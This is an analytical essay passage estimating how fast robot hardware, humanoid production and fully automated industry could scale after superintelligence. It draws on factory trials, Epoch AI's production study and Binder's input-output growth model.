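Binder's examples of split-hook prostheses and arm-mounted tools suggest that many jobs don't need good hands. Lee partly agrees. He thinks the human hand might always have an advantage at certain tasks, but says cheap, reliable robots with "crappy hands" could do most work if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs.

Something like this has already happened in warehouses, where changing the parcel removed the need for a better hand. Brooks describes how soft packaging and suction grippers developed together, until suction became the fastest and easiest way to pick up soft parcels.

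People can also divide a job among several machines. In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one contributor argues that a robot janitor would be extremely hard to build, but that separate simple machines could mop floors, stack chairs and change light bulbs. Another points out that better control software would reduce the need for expensive hardware, because builders now buy better sensors and soft grippers partly to make up for poor software.

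Dong Qinpeng, who leads robotics development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, says two-fingered grippers last well but can't handle the millions of different products that warehouses store. His company chose a three-fingered hand, which left enough room for sturdier motors and cables (彭海斌, 2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板*).

Brooks replies that redesigning workplaces for robots abandons what the humanoid companies promised, a robot that could do any existing job without changes to the workplace. This is a fair criticism of those companies, but a weak objection to Binder, who expects production to be reorganized around the machines.

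### Robots that fall over

Full-size walking robots are also dangerous to stand near. Human legs are springy and almost walk by themselves, but according to Brooks, current humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to keep their balance. When a robot stumbles, the motors put a lot of energy into its body, and if it falls anyway, its legs can swing out fast enough to injure somebody.

Small humanoid robots make full-size ones look safer than they are. A robot twice as large in every direction weighs eight times as much (2³), so Brooks reckons its motors must supply at least eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect regulators to let such robots share a space with people until someone invents a safer way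 for them to walk.

A commenter who seems to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories can keep walking robots apart from people, as they do with industrial arms. The commenter thought 24 months was a conservative estimate of how long it would take to make a robot safe enough to work outside its enclosure in industry. Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon.

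McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists what a humanoid robot would need, including limits on how hard it can push, flexible limbs, a way to recover from falls, and clear certification. Superintelligent engineers could probably design most of this quickly, but regulators would still want tests.

Many robots could avoid falling by using wheels, which Brooks expects humanoids to adopt before long. Factories also have flat floors, and their owners can put up barriers, so the risk of falls is a weak reason to expect a slow start there. The risk matters more for a robot that helps an elderly person up the stairs.

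### How long the parts last

Durability also limits how useful robot hands are. According to Dong, warehouse robots make 8,000 to 10,000 grips a day, but hands from leading makers last only 300,000 to 500,000 grips. At that rate, even the fairly simple hands Dong describes wear out in one to two months. Zhang says that dexterous hands with touch sensing cost at least 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and last from a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work.

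Some hands fail much sooner. The head of one robot company told 彭海斌 that hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire Robots called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles in load tests. The hands cost less than 10,000 yuan a pair, and the buyer found the failures understandable at that price.

The cost per grip is a hand's price divided by the number of grips it lasts. A $50,000 hand that lasts a million grips costs five cents a grip, or $500 for a day of 10,000 grips. That is about two-thirds of the $720 worth of labour that Binder's robot replaces in 24 hours. A $1,500 pair of hands that lasted 300,000 grips would cost half a cent a grip, or $50 a day. If the same pair broke after 50 lifts, each lift would cost $30.

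Laboratory tests can also use lighter loads than real work does. Honda's hand completed over 450,000 cycles, but only 24,000 of these involved lifting a five-kilogram weight. The hand may well be able to do many more of these lifts, but the test doesn't show that.

Robot hands that wear out quickly could still be practical if they are easy to repair. Many dexterous hands move their fingers with tendon-like cords, which slacken and are awkward to maintain. Zhongke Huisi has announced a hand whose cords can be replaced in three minutes at almost no cost. If it works as described, replacing a cord every week would be a minor nuisance, provided the motors and sensors lasted much longer.

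Arms are far more durable than hands. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reports that makers of industrial robots claim an average of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, but finds these claims hard to believe. Even a tenth of the lowest figure would mean more than five months of continuous running between failures, so motors and gears can last when they have enough room.

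#### Evidence from factories

Figure's second humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet metal for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Its forearm failed more often than any other component, because Figure had to fit wrist joints and electronics into a small space and keep them from overheating.

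Figure wanted its robots to load three parts correctly in each 84-second cycle, more than 99 per cent of the time. Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not release data on how well the robots met these targets. Figure's published totals work out at about 150 seconds for every three parts. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for the production line, so the robots may have been faster while they were working.

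The Chinese company AgiBot had a similar experience with its G2 robot at a factory that makes tablets. 彭海斌 reports that the company's staff arrived in December 2025 expecting an easy job, then had to fix dozens of problems with software, hardware and communications. The robot later achieved an impressive success rate of 99.9 per cent, though over only 140 hours of continuous running, which is less than six days (IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*).

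Agility has published some of the clearest figures on cost, because it is preparing to list its shares. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that the next version of Digit will cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 to set up and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. A year of software and maintenance alone costs more than Binder's whole robot. One Digit would cost $400,000 over the five years Agility expects it to last, or about $14 an hour if it works 16 hours every day and $38 if it works one shift each weekday.

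Nobody has yet tested the five-year estimate properly. Agility's robots have worked a combined total of over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but that is only slightly more than two robots would work in five years at 16 hours a day.

Batteries look like a smaller obstacle. McKinsey says most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge. A robot that ran for three hours and charged for one could still work 18 hours a day. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility is aiming for more than 20 hours a day with new batteries and faster charging.

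### One round of design

Better AI could help engineers solve these problems, but they usually have to build a part and break it to find its flaws. Suppose a company wants a dexterous hand that lasts a million grips, and each attempt takes about four months. The weeks below are illustrative.

| Step | Human engineers | With superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model the hand and simulate it | 8 weeks | Almost none |
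| Make the parts and assemble a prototype | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Run a wear test | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Find out what failed and plan the redesign | 3 weeks | Almost none |

If the company needs eight rounds, human engineers take about 32 months. If AI did all the thinking instantly, each round would still take six weeks of building and testing, so the company would finish in 48 weeks, nearly three times as fast.

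The wear test is hard to shorten. A test rig that closes the hand every two seconds, day and night, takes three weeks to make about 900,000 grips. Engineers could run the rig faster or use heavier loads, but the motors might then overheat and fail in a way they never would at work. Testing a hundred hands at once would show how much their working lives vary, but each hand would still need three weeks.

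Building many prototypes at once can also reduce the number of rounds needed. A human team might try one new tendon design, find that it frays, and try another in the next round. An AI could design 20 versions and have technicians build and test them all together. Better simulation would also rule out bad designs before anyone built them. If these methods cut eight rounds to three, the work would take 18 weeks. The time needed therefore depends more on how many rounds must happen one after another than on the total number of prototypes.

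Real design cycles reveal problems that a model might miss. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* describes a hand with 22 degrees of freedom and all its actuators in the forearm. This leaves more room in the hand but crowds the forearm, where Figure had the most trouble. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has acknowledged that a recent Optimus hand design failed, according to Teslarati.

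Figure responded to its failures by removing a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, so each motor controller communicates directly with the robot's main computer. A superintelligence might have spotted the weakness in the original drawings. If not, it could have gathered the same 1,250 hours of wear in 52 days by running one robot continuously, instead of waiting for months of factory shifts. It might still have missed problems that arise only in a particular factory, like many of those AgiBot had to fix.

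Changing the hand can also create more work on the software. Zhang says control models and their training data depend on the exact design of a hand, so engineers have to build the hand before they can collect the right data. With that approach, each redesign might add weeks of recording. Google has a model that adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, which suggests the delay could shrink a great deal, though fingers are harder to control than arms.

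If AI only had to make today's best hands tougher and easier to repair, a reasonable guess is that development would take about a year after superintelligence. It could take less time if simulations of wear became accurate, and more if the remaining problems needed new materials.

### New sensors and artificial muscles

An essay in Inference Magazine identifies a programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as a possible source of hardware that could do everything people do with their hands. The essay describes eleven of the programme's projects, and AI would probably speed up some far more than others.

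Three projects aim to give robots a better sense of touch. One team has made a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an electronic skin. Another locates pressure from changes in voltage across a conducting surface, and the third measures changes in magnetic fields. An AI could work out where to put the sensors and how to route their wires, balancing cost, flexibility and coverage. It would have more trouble predicting how a soft skin ages after thousands of scrapes against dirty metal.

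Five more projects are trying to replace electric motors with artificial muscles. Smaller motors waste more of their power as heat, which is a serious problem inside a finger. One team stacks layers of material that contain liquid droplets and electrodes. A current makes the electrodes squeeze the droplets, and the stack contracts. Other teams are working on braided muscles driven by air or liquid, soft pouches that move fluid around, and synthetic fibres. The fifth team is developing a rubbery material that contracts when electricity passes through it, but the material currently needs a very high voltage.

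The last three projects would reduce the number of gearboxes. One uses magnets in place of gears, another shrinks an existing magnetic actuator, and the third is developing clutches so several joints can share one gearbox. These look the easiest for AI to speed up, because engineers can already calculate magnetic forces accurately. Lowering the voltage of the rubbery muscle depends more on chemistry. An AI could suggest thousands of recipes, but a person or a laboratory robot would have to mix the promising ones and measure how they behaved.

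Lee suspects that matching the human body might take a completely different kind of technology, since human tissue heals after a cut and steel doesn't. He thinks it could take decades to develop. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. It covers fabric bellows that makers rate for millions of cycles, and lists self-repair among the advantages of newer experimental actuators. But these are separate achievements, and a useful hand would need to combine them with strength, speed and precise control.

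Such inventions would matter most for the jobs that remain after companies have redesigned tools and workplaces. The inventions would also take longer to spread. Existing suppliers can already make a hand that uses ordinary motors, but a new artificial muscle would first need its own factories.

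## How fast robots could be produced

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of how fast factories could produce robots once engineers had built one that could do most manual jobs. The researchers imagined a demand shock, in which robots suddenly become so useful that buyers want almost any number of them and money stops being a constraint. They then estimated how fast factories could be making robots three years later.

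The study assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots building more robots. A superintelligence would probably do better, so the estimates are most useful as a baseline.

### Current output

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and, based on the trend since 2022, how long production takes to double.

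| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Epoch AI puts more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut prices for four-legged robots to over 90 per cent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

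Forecasts depend heavily on how quickly production doubles. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million would take about 9.3 doublings, or 4.6 years if production doubled every six months and 9.3 years if it doubled every twelve. Reaching a billion a year would take another 6.6 doublings.

### Shipments in 2026

So far, growth has stayed close to the faster of those two rates. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a 2025 total of 16,000, the same as Epoch AI's. Counterpoint then counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, which is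 3.4 times the total for 2025, or a doubling about every seven months.

Other counts differ a good deal. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids (GDN Online, 2026), while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), which is over 50% higher than Smart Analytics Global's worldwide count. But the three research firms all found very fast growth, with shipments 3.7 to 5.3 times as high as in the first half of 2025.

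Chinese companies make nearly all of these robots. IDC put their share at 95 per cent, and Smart Analytics Global put it at over 97 per cent. Barclays had put it at around 85 per cent for 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

The buyers still differ considerably from those in Epoch AI's demand shock. Infox.ru reports that most of the recent growth came from robots that deal with the public in shops, amusement parks and public transport. One chain of Chinese amusement parks may have nearly 1,000 by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials. A pharmacy robot project has moved from a trial to regular operation, which is a better sign of useful work than robots greeting visitors.

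Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030. Shipments would then be doubling every 16 months, and at that pace they would reach 10 million a year around 2036. But such forecasts can be too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach around 28,000 in 2026. The five largest makers had shipped about 32,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint, although some of those probably went abroad.

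### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla's forecasts have been too high. Musk predicted that the company would make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. The research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune, estimated that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, while AgiBot and Unitree shipped over 5,000 each.

In October 2025, Musk planned to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The equipment is nearly on schedule. A year later, he said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line, but reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). He expects Tesla to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands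 still a problem*, 2026).

The line's output is still far below its capacity. It replaced the Model S and Model X lines at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, after those lines stopped making cars in early May 2026. By August, Tesla was making several hundred robots a week there, up from a few dozen in the spring (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, but at full capacity the line would make about 20,000 a week.

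Lambert attributes the difficulties to fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that can't maintain quality at volume. Tesla is also still changing parts of the design. Most of the robots stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection, so shipment counts may miss them.

Musk warned investors in July that Optimus would be the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made. A new car company can buy windscreens and mirrors from existing suppliers, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain", he said, according to a transcript from AllMind AI (2026), so Tesla has to set up new suppliers or make the parts itself. He expects output to stay low for a long time before it rises quickly.

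Agility is also far from its target of making 10,000 humanoids a year at its factory in Oregon. Epoch AI estimates that the factory makes 150 to 500. Chinese makers have expanded much faster, partly because they have suppliers nearby. Many of their robots, such as the child-sized G1, are also simpler than Optimus.

### What happened in wartime

Tesla's slow start might not be a good guide to how fast production could grow when everyone urgently wants robots. Epoch AI therefore looked at how much faster factories expanded production when a war suddenly increased demand. In the table, a growth factor of 1.25 means that production rose by 25 per cent a year. The speed-up is the later growth factor divided by the earlier one.

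| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
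| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI treats speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable. Production of four-legged robots currently grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A speed-up in that range would raise this to a factor of three to five, so production would double every 5 to 8 months. Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

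Demand for robots could be stronger than in any of these cases, because a machine that replaces a worker for a fraction of the cost would be very valuable to private buyers. But wartime governments could order a car company to stop making cars, while companies that wanted robots would have to outbid other customers for the same factories and parts.

Robot production could take years to build up, even with enormous government funding. The United States had such funding for synthetic rubber, but it started with almost no industry and needed four years to build one. In Ukraine, however, small workshops raised drone production to over 2 million a year without building large factories first. Production of simple robots might grow the same way, but a humanoid has far more precise parts than a small drone.

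### Factories

Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Epoch AI considers this a good comparison because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid robot. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

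Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor, equivalent to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These workforces are small by the car industry's standards, so a shortage of ordinary factory workers probably wouldn't hold up production.

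However, Epoch AI's floor-space estimate assumes that Agility will make 60 per cent of the 10,000 robots a year it hopes for. At the current rate of no more than 500 a year, making the same 10 million robots would take at least twelve times as much space. The assumption is still reasonable, since it means robot factories would make roughly as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars.

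### Gearboxes and other parts

Many robot parts are already plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are also abundant. Precision reducers, the gearboxes that connect motors to joints, are much scarcer.

Epoch AI's example humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. That is about thirty times as many humanoids as factories made in 2025.

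| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

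These ceilings assume that robot makers could buy every part in the world, leaving none for other machines, so the practical limits are lower. More elaborate hands would lower them further. Epoch AI says that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that if the industry adopted similar designs, a robot might need three times as many reducers as Epoch's example robot.

Suppliers can expand, though. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chipmaking does. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock. With one, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

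Once there were enough reducers for 1.25 million humanoids, the supply of torque sensors and encoders would limit production. At 10 million a year, every part in the table would be in short supply, and even the supply of servo motors would have to more than double. Many suppliers would therefore have to expand at the same time.

### Epoch AI's range for 2030

Epoch AI assumes that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. That starting point no longer looks very optimistic. Makers shipped 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000, and would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 even if shipments doubled only every ten months.

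Wartime speed-ups would then raise production to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's final estimate is lower, because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts suppliers to expand:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and builders finish several waves of factories on time.
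- More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

Other types of robot could be produced faster. Epoch AI's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year, and it thinks 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. Few of those machines could do a plumber's job, but drones could inspect power lines and four-legged robots could patrol building sites.

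### Converting the car industry

Based on weight, Todd estimates that converted car factories could produce about a billion robots a year, far above Epoch AI's range, and thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Without conversion, he expects it to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many of its early years.

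Tesla's conversion in Fremont gives some support to Todd's comparison by weight. The old lines could make about 100,000 cars a year at roughly two tonnes each, or 200 million kilograms. The million robots a year that Tesla plans would weigh 70 million kilograms at 70 kilograms each, about a third as much. Todd assumed half, which isn't far from Tesla's plan. But Tesla hasn't yet shown that the line can run at anything like that rate.

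We can learn little about gearboxes from this comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, a type of gearbox, which is 2,000 times current output. Car companies have a lot of gear-cutting equipment, but robot joints need greater precision than most car parts.

One of Todd's readers objects more broadly that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and a shortage of one part can stop production. The reader adds that every robot would need time for calibration and testing, and thinks that moving from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Tesla's problems with suppliers support the point about supply chains. The 20-year estimate looks too pessimistic, because Chinese makers already ship thousands of humanoids a month.

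Contributors to the forum discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* raise other objections:

- **People would still want cars.** This matters less than it seems, since converting only half the factories would halve Todd's figure and still leave 500 million robots a year.
- **Robots need more work per kilogram.** Besides the extra joints, humanoids use lighter, more expensive materials, and Todd accepts that he should have allowed for about twice as much processing.
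- **Batteries would run short.** Todd mentions a suggestion that a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's lithium production. That seems too high. His robot uses 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour battery holds 2.4 kilowatt-hours, and a billion of them would hold 2.4 billion. Epoch AI puts current battery production at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.
- **Upkeep would be expensive.** One contributor calculates that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and might need two engines and three transmissions. Todd concedes that his hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two.

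How long robots last also limits how many can be at work. If factories made 10 million a year and each robot lasted three years, the total would level off at 30 million. If each lasted one year, it would level off at 10 million.

### What a superintelligent planner could speed up

Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make the build-up two to ten times faster than past ones. One contributor to the forum discussion expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. In that contributor's example, an AI studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Ford and plans in a week how to refit existing factories. Six months later, the factories are making about a million robots a year.

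The first million robots are conceivable. They would need twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now, and suppliers might manage that by running their machines for more hours a day. Growing another thousandfold in the next six months would require building more machines, because a machine that already runs for eight hours a day can at most triple its output.

*AI 2027* has the same problem. In its scenario, factories make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is 24 times as many humanoids as current reducer production allows. Those factories would have to expand the whole gear industry in about a year, or use robots with simpler joints.

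A superintelligence could probably save the most time on design. Tesla installed a production line and then kept changing the robot, so some of the equipment may need replacing. A better designer might settle the design before anyone ordered tools for it. It could also design around scarce parts. Putting humanoids on wheels would remove most of the heavy leg joints and save planetary reducers. But the elbows would still need cycloidal reducers, and the current supply of those is also only enough for 500,000 robots, so the AI would have to redesign the arms too.

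Better planning could also let more of the work happen at the same time. Human managers usually wait for evidence of demand before they pay for a second factory, and suppliers wait for firm orders. An AI planner that people trusted could persuade investors to fund the factories, gear-cutting machines and parts plants together. It could also train new workers through headsets before the factories were finished.

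Construction would remain slow, because concrete has to harden and ships need weeks to carry heavy machines across an ocean. But builders in China and the West face the same physical limits, so most of the difference between eight months and two years must come from permits, organisation and the distance to suppliers. A superintelligence could close much of that gap if governments allowed it.

If parts are easy to get, a reasonable guess is that superintelligent planning would raise production to 10 million humanoids a year about two years after the demand shock, compared with three or more years in Epoch AI's baseline. Most of the first year would go to building factories and gear-making equipment. A tenfold speed-up would cut three years to under four months, less time than it takes to build a single factory.

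### Export controls and Chinese parts

Access to parts depends partly on governments. A 2026 Business Times article is titled *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China*. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's strong rare earth magnets, which robot motors use because they are light and powerful. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them, and Musk said the same month that the requirement had affected Optimus.

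A superintelligence could not issue Chinese export licences, but it could design motors that used less of the restricted material. Those motors would probably be heavier. It could also help other countries build magnet factories, but these would need raw materials from new mines and refineries, which usually take years to open. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) reports that American humanoid makers have begun to look for alternatives to China, and that Taiwanese companies hope to sell them complete actuators.

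China has the opposite weakness. MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that Chinese humanoid makers are rapidly replacing foreign hardware parts but still depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips could run short in America too. Musk told investors in July that Tesla would not have enough chips to expand Optimus production unless it built its own chip factory. A superintelligence would also need huge numbers of chips to run.

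If an American company developed superintelligence first, the best planner would be in the United States and the best parts suppliers would be in China. An agreement to trade could bring them together within weeks. Without one, American makers would have to build much of the supply chain themselves, which could add several years even with superintelligent help. A Chinese superintelligence would start with the suppliers and the faster builders, so it might produce robots sooner even if it arrived a year later.

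## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

Epoch AI's estimates mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. If machines could do nearly all the work in mines, steelworks, power stations and factories, industry could expand without hiring anyone. Its growth rate would then depend on how long its equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment.

The most detailed estimate is Binder's, in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes full automation but, at first, no other new technology. He uses US government records of what American industries bought from one another in 2017.

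### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

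An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which it can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

A simple example is an automated island with a power station and a machine works, whose equipment is all one kind of machine. To make 100 machines a year, the works needs 50 machines and 100 units of electricity. Generating that electricity takes another 75 machines, so 125 machines produce 100 new ones a year. If a tenth of the 125 wear out each year, 12.5 of the new machines replace them and 87.5 add to the stock. That is 70 per cent of 125, so the island's von Neumann growth rate is 0.7 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the number of machines doubles in about a year (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.7).

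Both industries affect the growth rate. If the power station needed 150 machines instead of 75, it would take 200 machines to produce the same 100 new ones a year, and the growth rate would fall to 0.4. The split of machines between the two industries also matters. With only 25 of the 125 machines at the power station, the island could generate enough electricity for just 33 new machines a year, and most of the works would stand idle. Growth would start at about 17 per cent a year and stay low until the power station had enough machines to supply the works.

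For a whole economy, the calculation uses the balance

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where:

- x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car.
- Dx replaces equipment and buildings that have worn out.
- B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is what the economy must add to grow at rate g.

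Nothing is left for households or exports. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which every industry's output covers these three uses, and the calculation also gives the mix of industries that achieves it. For the island's machines, the balance is 100 = 12.5 + 125g, so g is again 0.7. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, with about $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and public infrastructure.

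### From free labour to a realistic rate

Binder calculates that the American economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years, if labour cost nothing and factories ran the same hours as now. He then adds the costs and delays one at a time. The table also gives his results for what he calls emergency utilisation, in which factories run day and night, with pauses for maintenance, as they might in a war.

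| Costs included so far | Growth rate, current hours | Growth rate, emergency utilisation | Doubling time, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| About half of output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

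His main estimate is 0.59, which assumes emergency utilisation (longer hours) but no consumption. With the same costs and delays but without the longer hours, growth would be 0.45 and the doubling time about a year and a half. Longer hours might wear machines out sooner, but he calculates that this would lower the rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

The second row assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, and that one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130. If these costs were ten times higher and factories kept running their current hours, growth in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would fall from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is still very fast growth, but these figures from Binder's own table contradict his statement in his article that a tenfold increase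 would not significantly affect growth. Agility's next Digit robot will cost $200,000, which is much closer to the $300,000 robot body in the expensive case than to the $30,000 one in the central case.

Delays hold back a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. If everything doubles every year, materials tied up in a two-year building project contribute nothing while the rest of the economy grows fourfold. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, an average delay of six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, which is about normal in China.

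The last row divides output between reinvestment and consumption using a standard economic rule for weighing present against future consumption. People might save more than this rule implies if countries were competing for power. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, then after two years one that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of one that reinvested half.

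American industry isn't unusual. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using coarser tables, and found an average of 0.54 after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data looked unreliable. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39. The tables don't include China, which is an important gap because China makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots.

### Why robots would be a small part of the economy

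In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from under 5 per cent of output to nearly 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent.

Even in an economy where robots do all the physical work, a robot is cheap compared with what it operates. At Binder's prices, supplying a dollar's worth of physical labour a year requires about ten cents' worth of robot, while supplying a dollar's worth of electricity a year requires $7.60 worth of power stations and other equipment. Even if robots and computing were free, growth would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61. Cheaper power stations and machine tools would raise it much more.

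*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares industries by payback time, the time an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Oil and gas extraction takes 40 days, electricity generation 30, machine tools 29, and computing 10. The whole economy takes much longer to double because it has to reproduce all its equipment at once.

Energy is therefore the tightest limit, but not the only one. When Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, the economy can grow faster than the one in the table, at up to 1.15 a year. If energy were free, that maximum would rise to about 1.5, and machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

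This also means that poor robot hands matter much more if they prevent robots from doing jobs like maintaining a blast furnace than if they only raise the price of robots. A humanoid that cost three times as much as expected would slow growth only a little, provided it could do the work.

### Oil, copper and electricity

Iron is plentiful enough for an economy many times larger than today's. Copper is scarcer. The average ore mined in 1900 was about 2 per cent copper, and today it is about 0.5 per cent. Binder estimates that if the economy doubled, the poorest ore in use would be about 0.37 per cent copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. If the economy grew tenfold, they would need 3.3 times as much. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium, which is abundant, in many cables and motors, although aluminium motors are larger.

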